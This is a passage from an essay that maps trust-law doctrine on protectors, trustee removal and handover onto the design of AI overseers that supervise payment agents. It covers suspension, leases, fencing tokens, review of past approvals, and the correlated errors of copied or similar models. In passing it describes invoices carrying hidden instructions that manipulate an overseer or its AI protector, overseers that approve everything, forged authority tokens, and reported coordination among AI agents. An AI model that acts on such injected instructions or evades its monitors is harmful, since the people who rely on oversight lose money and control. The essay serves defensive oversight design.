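The Missouri case began with a car accident in 1996 that left Robert McLean paralysed. His lawyer, Michael Ponder, won him a large settlement, which went into a trust to supplement his public benefits, with Ponder as protector. When the first trustees resigned in 1999, Ponder appointed two other lawyers and the law firm of one of them. The new trustees had referred clients to Ponder over the years, and he had shared some of the fees with them.

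McLean's mother, who later became trustee, sued Ponder. She alleged that McLean and his lawyer had warned Ponder in 2000 that the trustees were misspending the money, and that Ponder had done nothing. She put the loss at more than $500,000.

The trial court held that Ponder had no duty to supervise the trustees and dismissed the claim. On appeal, Judge Burrell sent the case back. The deed gave Ponder his powers "in a fiduciary capacity" and protected him only if he acted in good faith, so he probably had some duty. But the deed did not make clear what that duty was. The other two judges agreed reluctantly. One, Nancy Rahmeyer, refused to equate a right to remove trustees with a duty to remove them.

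Before the trial, the lower court ruled that Ponder, the trust protector, did not have to monitor the trustees but could not ignore conduct that threatened the purposes of the trust. IFC Review's *The Trust Protector in the US* reports that the court also ruled that he may have had a duty to remove a trustee once he knew of such conduct. The claim failed because nobody proved that his inaction had caused the loss, according to Midpage's case summary, *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust*. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in his favour in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder* (2013).

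So a trust can have a protector with full power to dismiss bad trustees, yet no one with a duty to look for them. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes (2013), trustees did not have to monitor the protector either unless the deed required it, so under a deed like McLean's, neither the trustees nor the protector would have had to monitor the other.

The payment company can avoid this gap by requiring its protector to read the overseer's test results and to decide within a fixed time. In the earlier example, an overseer that missed 30% of harmful actions cost the company an extra $21,000 a day. If the protector checked the results once a week and no alarm sounded in between, such an overseer would stay in place for 3.5 days on average and cost the company about $73,500. With daily checks, the averages would be half a day and $10,500.

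The system should also record when each alarm reached the protector and when the protector responded. Investigators could then add up the fraudulent payments the overseer approved between those two times, which is the kind of evidence missing from the Missouri case.

The McLean deed also let Ponder give up his power to remove a particular trustee, in a way that would bind later protectors. The X Trusts' protectors can waive their powers too. A company should not let its protector do this, since a fraudster who could not capture the overseer might instead persuade the protector to give up the power to remove it.

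### People, an outside firm or another AI

The payment company could give the removal power to a committee of its own staff, to an outside firm or to a different AI system. Suppose the overseer starts to approve everything. It would then let through all ten harmful actions a day, while a standby that misses 5% would let through an average of 0.5. If each of the extra 9.5 costs $8,400, as before, keeping the bad overseer costs the company about $3,300 an hour.

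| Protector | Time to decide after an alarm at 3 a.m. | Extra loss if the bad overseer stays in office until then | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff committee that meets at 9 a.m. | 6 hours | $20,000 | Test results, samples of the log, knowledge of the business |
| Outside firm on call | 1 hour | $3,300 | Whatever the contract lets it see |
| A different AI system | 1 minute | $55 | The whole log |

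The AI system's large apparent advantage mostly disappears if the payment system automatically suspends the overseer at the first alarm, as recommended in the earlier calculation. A day's suspension costs only $500, so the committee can wait until morning.

Detecting the fault may take longer than deciding what to do about it. If the company's 25 fake payments arrive evenly through the day, an overseer that starts approving everything will approve the fifth one, and set off the alarm, after four to five hours. By then it will have cost the company around $14,000. Testing more often would save more money than cutting the protector's decision time from an hour to a minute.

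A very fast protector also has more chances to be wrong. Suppose the AI system assesses the overseer every minute and wrongly condemns it once in 100,000 assessments. At 1,440 assessments a day, it would dismiss a good overseer about every 69 days. Over 1,000 days, the company would spend nearly $290,000 on about 14 unnecessary replacements, to catch an overseer that goes bad perhaps once in that time. If the AI system could only suspend the overseer, the same mistakes would cost about $7,000.

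Access to the whole log helps the AI protector, but it can also expose it to manipulation. A fraudster may have hidden instructions in an invoice to make the overseer approve it, and the same instructions may work on the protector when it reads that invoice. The risk is greater if the two systems are copies of one model. Showing the AI protector only the test results, payment amounts and verdicts would be safer.

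An AI protector may also work from outdated instructions. In a 2012 Jersey case that Briggs and Richards discuss, a protector fell out with most of the adult beneficiaries because he saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer" of the settlor's wishes, although his duty was to the beneficiaries. If the payment company relaxes a rule in June and nobody updates the AI protector, it may fault the overseer for following the new rule.

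An outside firm has seen many overseers fail and does not depend on the company's managers for promotion. But it needs access to the log, which contains suppliers' bank details, and it may sell other services to the company or the provider. The contract should give the firm direct access to the test results, so that neither the overseer nor the team that runs it can filter them.

A committee of staff knows the business best but can be hard to assemble. If each of three members is reachable on 80% of nights, independently of the others, all three are reachable on about 51% of nights and at least two on about 90%. The committee should be able to act by majority, as the McLean deed allowed for joint protectors. Under the Billevese Trust's unanimity rule, the company would have no working protector on about half of all nights.

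The company can combine the three. Fixed rules, or a different AI system with a short list of triggers, could suspend the overseer within seconds. The next day, the committee would review the outside firm's test results and decide whether to remove the overseer. If so, it would choose the permanent replacement from the list of tested overseers.

### Who removes the protector

Trust deeds often let protectors choose their own successors. The clause in the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021) lets a protector name a successor in advance, who takes over as soon as the protector resigns, dies or becomes incapable. This avoids a vacancy, but it lets a bad protector pass the office to an ally. Ponder appointed the next protector before he resigned, the father in Jersey appointed his sons in one of the two trusts, and the Class A protectors in Guernsey wanted to choose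 their replacement.

The arrangement in the X Trusts is also circular, because the trustees have the default power to appoint protectors and so may choose the person who can remove them in an emergency. They can't dismiss a protector they dislike, so the problem arises only when the office is empty or a protector leaves without naming a successor.

With AI systems, a company may unintentionally give the overseer control over the protector that is meant to be able to remove it. Suppose the protector is an AI system whose settings the payment agents can edit, and the overseer reviews those edits. An overseer that approves everything would also approve an edit that switched off the protector. The company should keep the protector's settings and credentials where neither the overseer nor the payment agents can change them.

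Someone must still be able to remove the protector. Bernheim could dismiss the Class B protectors herself, but she needed a court to remove the others. Mills & Reeve say the court could remove them only because they were fiduciaries, which suggests that a protector with purely personal powers might be much harder to remove.

Such a protector may still be subject to some control. In a 2013 Bermudian case, also discussed by Briggs and Richards, the deed said the protector owed no fiduciary duty to anyone. He was the main beneficiary and used his power to refuse another beneficiary access to the trust's accounts. The court held that he still had to use that power in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries.

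Trustees may also ask for a protector's removal, as one did in *In the matter of FA Trust and FB Trust* (Hargun, 2021). An AI overseer could have a similar right to report its protector, for example if the protector found a way to send it instructions about particular payments. The report should go to a person and should not delay the overseer's suspension, because an overseer under an attacker's control would probably report its protector too.

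In the payment company, the power to remove the protector could belong to the board of directors or a senior executive outside the payments department. Either would use it rarely and would not have to be available at night. The same board or executive should also appoint the next protector, consulting the old one only if it is leaving on good terms. If they remove a protector for protecting a bad overseer, they should have someone else review the protector's recent decisions, starting with the alarms it dismissed as false.

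## Handover: moving power and records to the successor

A protector can replace a trustee in a day, but the old trustee still has almost everything the successor needs for the job. If the solicitor dismisses the brother and appoints a trust company to manage the flats, the company is responsible for the building at once, even though the brother still has the keys, the cheque book and the files. A dismissed AI overseer may likewise still have working credentials, half-finished reviews and the only log of its decisions.

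### What the old trustee still has to do

Section 707 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a trustee who has resigned or been removed to deliver the trust property promptly. Until then, the trustee keeps a trustee's duties and the powers needed to protect the property. The brother can still have a burst pipe repaired, but he should not sell a flat.

The old trustee loses these leftover powers if a co-trustee remains in office, because the co-trustee can handle jobs like calling the plumber. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws notes in its comment that a court can also appoint a special fiduciary so that the old trustee does not have to act. A payment company with a standby overseer is like a trust with a co-trustee, so it can end the old overseer's powers immediately. In a planned upgrade, it might let the old overseer finish the reviews it has started.

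A trustee who has died can't hand anything over, and the Code does not require the executors to finish the work. A crashed overseer can't hand over its records either, so they need to be stored elsewhere beforehand. Section 810 requires that, where feasible, the trust's ownership of an asset appear in the records of an outsider such as a bank or broker, because a trustee's own books carry too great a risk of mistake or theft. The company's payment system should likewise store the log and the queue of pending actions, and should let the overseer add entries but not change them.

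The departing trustee must also send the main beneficiaries a final report of the trust's property, debts, receipts and payments, unless a co-trustee remains. An overseer's report would list open cases, running totals and every credential it holds. If the overseer is leaving because it misbehaved, the payment system should compile the report instead.

### Moving the title

In England, the deed that appoints a new trustee usually transfers the trust property as well. Under *Trustee Act 1925, Section 40* (1925), it does so without a separate conveyance, even if it does not mention the transfer. Exceptions include some shares, which change hands only when the company that issued them updates its register, and leases that could be forfeited if transferred without the landlord's consent.

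Credentials fall into similar groups. If the payment system gives its permissions to "the overseer in office", an engineer can move them all by changing one setting. But the bank may keep its own list of authorised signers, and a fraud-data supplier may forbid the company to transfer its licence without consent. The company should list these exceptions and obtain the consents before it needs them.

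Unlike a deed, adding the new overseer's key to a list does not remove the old one, so the engineer must revoke that separately.

### Arguments over money

Trustees can be personally liable for debts they incur for the trust, and they have a right to recover proper expenses from its property. A departing trustee who expects a lawsuit may therefore want to keep some of the property as security.

That happened in *Meritus Trust Company Limited v Butterfield Trust (Bermuda) Limited*, decided by the Supreme Court of Bermuda in 2017. Butterfield stopped being trustee of two trusts in December 2016, while facing a threatened claim about its management. It wanted to hold back enough trust property to cover its defence, which it estimated would cost $5 million. The court refused because a trustee's claim on the property survives a transfer to a new trustee, so Butterfield would remain protected after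 handing everything over. The claim is normally lost when a trustee pays a beneficiary, because the money leaves the trust. The court also refused to make the new trustee sign a contract promising to cover Butterfield's costs.

Jersey has the opposite rule, which the Bermudian judge quoted. A departing trustee there may demand reasonable security before surrendering the property. *Oakhurst Property Developments (Lowndes Square No. 2) Ltd & Ors v Blackstar* concerns a deed that goes further by delaying the removal itself until the trustee has reasonable security, so an argument about money can keep an unwanted trustee in office.

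Handovers can also stall because neither side helps the other. In the High Court of Justice's *Belen Clarisa Velutini Perez v Equiom Trust Corporation (UK) Limited & Anor* (2022), a 98-year-old woman with between $30 million and $50 million in a trust lost confidence in the trustees. She revoked the trust in November 2021 and set up a similar one with a new trustee. Moving the investments, which should have been the easy part, took four months, and the old trustees kept back $1.5 million of them. After seven months the other assets still had not moved, although putting them into the trust had taken only about three months.

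In *Velutini Perez v Equiom Trust Corporation (UK) Ltd & anr* (2023), the old trustees supplied records piecemeal and asked for ink signatures without explaining why. The new trustee may not have finished its own checks when the handover began. Each side wrote a plan of the steps required, but they never agreed on one. The lawsuit cost more than £500,000. According to the WTLR report, the court let the old trustees hold back only $500,000, for 12 months, and cut their right to recover costs from the assets to 70% of the usual amount.

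An AI overseer's provider may have an unpaid invoice or fear a lawsuit over bad approvals, and may refuse to release the log. The contract should follow the Bermudian rule and require the provider to deliver everything before arguing about money. It should also let the provider keep a copy of the log, which gives it less reason to delay. Toby Graham, a lawyer at Farrer & Co, advises trustees who retire during a lawsuit to copy the documents they need for their defence. Both sides should agree on a single list of steps, with a named person and a deadline for each.

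### Outsiders who have not heard

If the brother sells the building's old boiler a week after his removal, to a dealer who doesn't know about it, section 1012 of the Uniform Trust Code protects the dealer as if the brother were still trustee. English explains that older law could hold someone who paid a trustee responsible if the trustee then misused the money, so people studied trust deeds closely or did business elsewhere. The drafters thought beneficiaries would gain more from easier trade than from safeguards that had largely failed.

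A supplier deserves similar protection if it ships goods because of a confirmation that the old overseer sent a minute after its removal. The company should pay, since the supplier could not have known about the removal. But the company's own payment system can check in milliseconds which overseer is in office, so it should reject any approval sent by the old overseer after its removal, before any money is paid.

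The protection ends when the outsider learns of the change, so the company should tell its bank and suppliers quickly. The Code gives a new trustee 60 days to notify the main beneficiaries, which would be far too slow here.

Under Section 1013, a trustee can prove their authority with a short certificate instead of the whole trust deed. The certificate names the current trustee, describes the trustee's powers and states how many co-trustees must sign. It leaves out who gets what from the trust, so that information stays private. People who rely on the certificate without knowing of an error in it are protected, and someone who demands the full deed in bad faith may have to pay damages.

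An overseer's certificate could state which overseer is in office, the largest payment it may approve and how many approvals a payment needs. It should leave out the overseer's instructions, because a fraudster could use them to design a payment the overseer would approve. A trustee signs the certificate personally, so a dismissed trustee may still have a convincing one. The company should instead have a separate program issue the overseer's certificate and make it expire within minutes.

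### Authority that expires

An engineer can revoke the old overseer's credentials by telling every system to reject them, but a system that is offline at that moment will not receive the instruction. The alternative is to grant authority only for short periods. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time.

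Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server will not let anyone change that file without the computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. A short lease keeps this wait short but needs frequent renewal. Using data from a working file system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten seconds was a good compromise. It cut the server's total traffic by 27% compared with checking every time, and a lease that never expired would have saved little more.

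For the payment company, a small program (the registry) could record which overseer is in office and renew its lease every few seconds. To remove the overseer, the protector tells the registry to stop renewing the lease. The lease should not be too short, because even a good overseer will lose its authority if the registry crashes and the lease runs out. A one-minute lease would outlast a brief crash. If the overseer approved everything during its last minute, it would let through an average of 10 ÷ 1,440 = 0.007 harmful actions, or one per 144 removals.

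Gray and Cheriton limit their guarantee to faults such as crashes and lost messages, so the payment system has to enforce the lease in case a holder ignores the expiry date. Clocks can disagree, so the overseer should stop a few seconds before the lease expires.

### Overseer 7 wakes up

Even an honest overseer can act after its lease has expired. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2016) explains that a program may freeze without detecting it, for example while the computer tidies its memory, which has occasionally taken minutes. Messages can also arrive late. In one incident at the software company GitHub, the network delayed them by about 90 seconds. Checking the lease just before acting doesn't solve the problem, because the program may freeze between the check and the action.

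Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lease passes to a new holder. Every order carries its sender's number, and the system that receives the orders rejects any number lower than the highest it has seen. Suppose the payment company numbers its overseers in this way:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The registry renews overseer 7's lease for one minute. |
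| 14:00:50 | Overseer 7 decides to approve a payment of $8,400 but freezes before it sends the verdict. |
| 14:01:00 | The lease expires. The registry puts the standby in office as overseer 8 and tells the payment system. |
| 14:01:05 | Overseer 8 reviews the same payment, which is still in the queue. It notices that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday and blocks the payment. |
| 14:03:00 | Overseer 7 wakes, unaware that any time has passed, and sends its approval with the number 7. |
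| 14:03:00 | The payment system compares 7 with 8, rejects the approval and records the attempt. |

Without the numbers, the payment system might treat the approval as the latest instruction and send the money. The registry's announcement of the change also matters. In Kleppmann's version, a new number reaches the receiving system only with an order that carries it, so an approval from overseer 7 would still have counted at 14:01:03. The coordination software etcd includes a demonstration in which a storage program rejects a late write from a client that has lost its lease, and Hazelcast builds fencing tokens into one of its products.

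The numbers have to come from a reliable source. Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, which grants a lease when a majority of five servers agree. If one server's clock jumps forward, it may release its vote early, and two programs can then hold the lease at once. Redlock has no rising number to show which lease came later. A counter on a single machine would provide one, but that machine may fail, and counters on several machines may stop matching. The registry could therefore run on a group of machines that agree on the order of events, as in Castro and Liskov's method.

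Fencing tokens are meant for programs that are late, but a hostile program could write 9 on its approval. To prevent this, the registry should link each number to one overseer's signing key, and the payment system should check both. The payment system must also be the only route to the money. If the bank accepts overseer 7's signature directly and does not check numbers, the approval at 14:03 will go through.

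### Switching without a jump

Control engineers have a related problem when they replace a controller on a running machine. Suppose a controller heats a tank by opening a steam valve. Many controllers calculate the valve opening *u* from two terms:

*u* = *K* × *e* + *I*

Here *e* is the current error (how many degrees the tank is below its target), *K* is how strongly the controller reacts to it, and *I* is a correction the controller has built up from past errors. The old controller has the valve 60% open, and the tank is 2 degrees too cold. A new controller with *K* = 5 and no history starts with *I* = 0, so it sets the valve to 5 × 2 + 0 = 10%, almost closing it although the tank needs heat.

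In a bumpless transfer, engineers choose the new controller's *I* so that its first output equals the old controller's last output. Here *I* = 60 − 5 × 2 = 50, so the valve stays at 60%. The new controller then adjusts the valve gradually in its own way.

An overseer's next decision also depends on its earlier ones. Suppose the company lets a supplier receive at most $20,000 a day without a person's approval, and overseer 7 has approved $18,000 by noon. If overseer 8 starts its count at zero, the supplier can receive $38,000 that day. The payment system should calculate such totals from the payments actually sent and give them to overseer 8 before the switch.

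In a planned upgrade, the company can run both overseers on the same actions for a week and adjust the new one's strictness until the payment agents would see no sudden change at the switch. But this kind of bumpless transfer is suitable only if the old controller's last output was about right. If overseer 7 was approving everything, overseer 8 should block far more from its first minute, even though the agents will see a sudden change.

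### What the successor should read

Overseer 8 needs to know about unfinished cases. Suppose 40 payments are waiting for an employee or supplier to answer a question. If overseer 8 has to ask again and each question takes someone ten minutes, a clean start adds nearly seven hours of work and annoys people who have already replied.

But overseer 7's notes may be wrong. A note that a supplier is "verified, no further checks needed" would save time if it were true. If a fraudster tricked overseer 7 into writing it, the note could deceive overseer 8 too. The company has three main options.

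| | Full transfer | Raw logs only | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseer 8 receives | Everything, including overseer 7's notes and summaries | Requests, verdicts, times and other people's replies | Its own instructions, the queue and the payment totals |
| Work to repeat | Almost none | Judging the open cases again | Judging them again and asking all 40 questions again |
| How old errors can spread | Through the notes, directly | Through past verdicts, or instructions hidden in an invoice | Through the queue, if it contains a fraudster's text |

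A full transfer suits a planned upgrade in which the old overseer has passed its recent tests. After misbehaviour, transferring raw logs is usually better, because the replies are still useful even if overseer 7's verdicts on them are not. The payment system should also hide those verdicts from overseer 8, which may otherwise treat them as precedents. If an attacker may have altered the logs, a clean start is worth seven hours of work. None of these options removes a fault that both overseers acquired in training.

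The company can seal the notes rather than destroy them. Once overseer 8 has given its own verdict on a case, the company can unseal the notes on that case and compare the two. If overseer 8 would block a supplier marked as verified in the notes, an employee can find out who verified it and how. The company can release any notes that prove correct.

### Checking past approvals

Section 812 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a new trustee to take reasonable steps to recover property from the old trustee and to put right any breach of trust it knows the old trustee committed. The new trustee need not pursue a claim that would cost more than it is likely to bring in, and a Kansas court said much the same in 1920. The beneficiaries can also excuse the new trustee from pursuing a claim.

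The word "knows" is a deliberate restriction, since the second Restatement of Trusts, an earlier statement of American trust law, did not limit the duty to known breaches. The restriction spares a new trustee from auditing decades of accounts, but it also gives them little reason to look for breaches. An AI overseer can reread old cases with little effort, so the company should require a review of them whenever it replaces an overseer for misbehaviour.

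The review should start with payments that overseer 7 approved but the bank has not yet sent. The payment system can return these to the queue, and overseer 8 can judge them like new ones.

For payments already sent, the company first has to decide how far back to go. The last day on which overseer 7 clearly passed its tests is a sensible limit. Suppose that was ten days ago and that overseer 7 has since missed 30% of the ten harmful actions a day. It has then approved 30 harmful actions among roughly 100,000. If a fraction *q* of the approvals is bad, a random sample of *n* approvals contains at least one bad one with probability

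1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.0003 and *n* = 150, this is about 4%, so a random sample would probably miss the problem.

Like the routine human checks, the sample should concentrate on risky payments. Suppose 1,000 of the approvals involved a new supplier or changed bank details, and these included 20 of the 30 harmful ones. Then *q* = 0.02, and a sample of 150 from this group has about a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful approval.

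A sample shows whether there is a problem, but finding the individual payments requires a full review. If overseer 8 can handle 20,000 actions a day and new work takes up half of that, it can reread the 1,000 risky approvals in 2.4 hours and the other 99,000 in just under ten days. With the error rates assumed earlier (it misses 5% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones), the two groups give very different results:

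| | Risky approvals | All the others |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to reread | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmful ones found | 19 of 20 | 9 or 10 of 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 990 |
| Staff time at ten minutes per flag | 5 hours | 167 hours |

The first group is clearly worth the effort. The test in Section 812 helps with the second. If each harmful payment was for $8,400 and fully recoverable, the company would get back about $80,000 for the 167 hours, or $480 an hour. If only a tenth were recoverable, it would get back $48 an hour, which may not cover the wages. Recovery becomes less likely as the money is transferred onward, so the company should reread the most recent payments first.

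## When the overseer and its replacement are copies of the same model

A careful handover is little use if the new overseer makes the same mistakes as the old one. That can easily happen if the replacement is a copy, meaning another instance of the same model with the same weights (the numbers learned in training that the model uses to compute its answers). If overseer 7 approved fraudulent payments because of something in its weights, overseer 8 will approve them too. The payment agents may also run on this model, in which case they and both overseers could overlook the same fraud.

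Trust law has its own successors that are new in name only, particularly where the trustee is a company.

### How American tax law defines independence

If a settlor gives property to a trust but keeps control of it, American law may tax her as if she still owned it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once applied this idea strictly. In *Rev. Rul. 79-353* (1979), it treated a settlor as if he held the trustee's own powers because he could replace the corporate trustee without giving a reason, even though he could not appoint himself. But in *Estate of Wall v. Commissioner* (1993), the U.S. Tax Court sided with the estate of Mrs Wall, who could replace the trustee of her daughter's trust only with a trust company "completely independent from the Grantor".

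The IRS then gave way. Under the IRS's *Revenue Rule 95-58* (1995), a settlor may keep an unrestricted power to dismiss the trustee and choose another, as long as the new one is not "related or subordinate" to her. Section 672(c), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions and rules*, lists the people and companies this covers:

- her husband, if he lives with her, and her parents, descendants, brothers and sisters
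- her employees
- a company in which she and the trust hold enough shares to matter for control, and that company's employees
- a junior employee of a company where she is an executive.

The list excludes anyone with a substantial stake in the trust that the power in question could harm, presumably because that person has a reason to resist the settlor. It includes the brother who manages the flats, however honest he is, but not the settlor's oldest friend. For some purposes the law also presumes that a related or subordinate trustee will do what the settlor wants, so anyone who says otherwise has to prove it.

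Before installing a replacement, the payment company could use a similar list to check whether the new model has the same weights as the old one, comes from the same provider, or was trained on the old one's output. It should presume that a related model shares the fault until tests show otherwise.

A limit from the Code of Federal Regulations would suit a panel of overseers. To qualify for one tax exception, the settlor can't be a trustee, and no more than half of the trustees may be related or subordinate parties who follow her wishes. A family trust company in an IRS letter ruling had a similar limit for its directors, which makes sense because a company can look independent while relatives run it. On a panel of three, this limit would allow one copy of the payment agents' model. If every action needs two approvals, that copy can't approve anything alone.

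### Appointing oneself under another name

In *Re Skeats' Settlement* (1889), the English judge Kay held that someone with the power to choose trustees could not properly choose himself. Ramjohn's *Express power* quotes his reason: "A man should not be judge in his own case". Australian courts doubt this rule. According to Burgess's *The key cases to consider when exercising appointor powers* (2024), the court in *Baba v Sheehan* (2019) thought such a person could probably appoint himself unless the deed forbade it.

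A deed that forbids people from appointing themselves trustee may still leave a gap. Under the deed in the High Court of Australia's *Montevento Holdings Pty Ltd & Anor v Scaffidi & Anor* (2012), an individual who was both a beneficiary and the person choosing the trustee could not become trustee. Eugenio Scaffidi was both, so he appointed a company of which he was the only director and shareholder. The court unanimously allowed this because the clause did not extend to companies. In another Australian case that Burgess describes, a broader clause worked better. It barred anyone from using the power in their own favour, and the court applied it to a company that the holder of the power heavily influenced.

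Replacing a trustee with its own affiliate is the closest legal parallel to installing a copy. If the payment company's rule bars only overseer 7 from returning, an engineer could start the same weights under the name overseer 8 without breaking it, so the rule has to identify the model by its weights.

New Zealand's courts have looked more at the purpose of an appointment. In *Raewyn Phyllis Cooper v Marcus Robert William Pinney* (2024), Pinney could appoint and remove the trustees of a trust whose deed required at least two trustees to act unanimously. His former partner argued that he could still take control by appointing someone who would follow his directions, or a company he wholly controlled. The Supreme Court disagreed, because using the power to take sole control would be improper and each trustee had to act independently. Every decision had to come from "a meeting of the minds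 of more than one trustee" (Supreme Court of New Zealand, 2024). Three copies of one model would hardly meet that standard, even if each cast its own vote.

The same court, the Supreme Court of New Zealand, allowed a self-appointment that week in *Legler v Formannoij* (2024). The trust deed required a trustee independent of the beneficiaries, unless a company was the only trustee. After her co-trustee retired, a widow looked for a replacement, then appointed a company she controlled and resigned. The majority upheld the appointment because her stepchildren had not proved that she meant to benefit herself at their expense. The Chief Justice dissented because she thought taking complete control was itself an improper purpose.

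Courts can ask a widow why she appointed her own company, but a copy has no such purpose to examine. The legal tests are also meant to find trustees who would take orders from someone else, so two honest strangers pass them even if both learned the same mistaken idea about leases at law school. Similarly, a copy can repeat overseer 7's mistakes without taking orders from it or having any contact with it. AI agents can also act together, and in August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported unsanctioned coordination among them.

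So the company has to ask what the replacement has in common with the old overseer.

| Replacement for overseer 7 | What the two share | Nearest parallel in a trust |
|---|---|---|
| A copy, with the same or new instructions | All the weights | The same people under a new company name |
| An earlier version of the model | Most of its training | The same firm before a change of management |
| Another model from the same provider | Some training data and methods | A sister company |
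| A model from another provider | Probably much public text | An unconnected firm with similarly trained staff |

### Where the fault is

Replacing an overseer with a copy of the same model fixes some faults but not others. The table below separates original training from fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so a copy inherits its effects, but a version from before the fine-tuning does not.

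| Source of the fault | Example | Does a fresh copy cure it? | Does an earlier version? | Does a different model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or input | Hidden text in an invoice convinces overseer 7 that a supplier needs no checks | Yes, unless it reads the same text | Yes, unless it reads the same text | Yes, and the text may not work on it |
| Later fine-tuning | The provider trains the model to raise fewer false alarms, and it becomes too lenient | No | Yes | Probably |
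| Weights from the original training | The model has always overlooked a certain kind of altered invoice | No | Only if it predates that training | Probably |
| Training data shared across models | No public text describes a new kind of fraud | No | No | Perhaps not |

The company's instructions can also be at fault. If they tell the overseer to approve every payment below $10,000 to a known supplier, any replacement that receives them will do the same.

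Engineers can often find the source of a fault by repeating the decisions that went wrong. Suppose overseer 7 approved 30 harmful payments in its last ten days. The engineers give these payments to a fresh copy that has none of overseer 7's notes. If the copy blocks most of them, the fault was probably in overseer 7's conversation. If it approves them, the engineers try an earlier version and then a different model. If every model approves them, the engineers should suspect the instructions or shared training data, though the available information may not have been enough for anyone to recognise the fraud.

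A fresh copy without the fault will probably still approve about five of the 30 harmful payments that Overseer 7 missed, because Overseer 7 checked about 100 harmful payments in those ten days and normally misses 5%. A copy with the fault will approve nearly all 30. The engineers should run each payment several times, because a model may give different answers to the same question.

This comparison needs access to an earlier version. A company that rents its overseer should ask the provider to keep the last version that passed its tests available, and to say for how long.

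### Why a copy may be the right choice

After a simple crash, nothing is wrong with the overseer's judgment, so a copy is close to ideal. It can start in seconds and is just as capable as the original. The company also knows how the model behaves, both from testing it with 750 fake harmful payments a month and from suppliers' complaints about wrongly blocked invoices. A new model would need a month of tests before the company knew its error rate as well, and the payment agents would have to adapt to different decisions in the meantime.

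A fresh copy of the same model can be worth trying even after the overseer misbehaves. Suppose the standby has taken over, and engineers can start and test a fresh copy for $500. Choosing, testing and installing a different model costs $20,000, as before. If the test were perfect, trying the copy first would save money on average whenever the copy had more than a 2.5% chance of being healthy (500 ÷ 20,000).

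But the daily test of 25 fake payments fails to detect about 9% of overseers that miss 30% of harmful actions. If a bad copy passes and stays in office until the next day's test, it costs an extra $21,000. With *p* as the chance that the copy is healthy, trying it first costs on average

500 + (1 − *p*) × (20,000 + 0.09 × 21,000)

This is less than $20,000 if *p* is above about 11%. The company can estimate *p* from its records of how often a fresh start has solved the problem. The test should include the payments that led to overseer 7's removal, since the usual fakes may not trigger the same fault.

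### Separate programs that failed together

If the copy fails as well, the company needs a different model, and may assume that a model from another provider will make different mistakes. Software engineers made a similar assumption about programmers when they developed N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the machine runs every version and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest in the method, because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

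In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

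Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their measured failure rates would predict only about 126 if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both universities, so belonging to the same university did not explain the shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong.

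*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who had criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, which still leaves room for a benefit. The same probably applies to overseers. A skilfully forged invoice is hard for any model to detect, so models from three providers may all approve it.

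### How similar different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In another dataset, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

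Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger group of models and 2.2 in the smaller, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, so a list of related companies would have missed this pair.

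The payment company needs to know how often two overseers would misjudge the same payments, which the 60% figure does not measure. An overseer can only approve or block, so two that both misjudge a payment always give the same wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure, *k*, that can show this. Like Cohen's kappa, *k* corrects for chance agreement, and it bases that correction on the two models' accuracy. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, but *k* can be calculated from yes-or-no verdicts alone.

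If two overseers each catch 95% of fake harmful payments and their errors are independent, they will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. *k* is zero when their errors are independent and one when they always catch and miss the same payments.

Goel and colleagues used their full measure to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would use as an overseer. Most models in both studies are now several generations old. If the trend has continued, today's models will make even more similar mistakes, and a company that buys the most accurate model from each of three providers may get less variety than it expects.

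### Three overseers with a common cause

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly separate components fail together. When three overseers each missed 5% of harmful actions independently, a majority vote missed only 0.7%. Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of forgery that none of the three can recognise. This cause makes all three miss 2.5% of harmful actions. On the remaining 97.5%, each overseer misses a fraction *q* independently, and its total has to stay at 5%:

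0.025 + 0.975 × *q* = 0.05

So *q* is about 0.0256, and the majority misses

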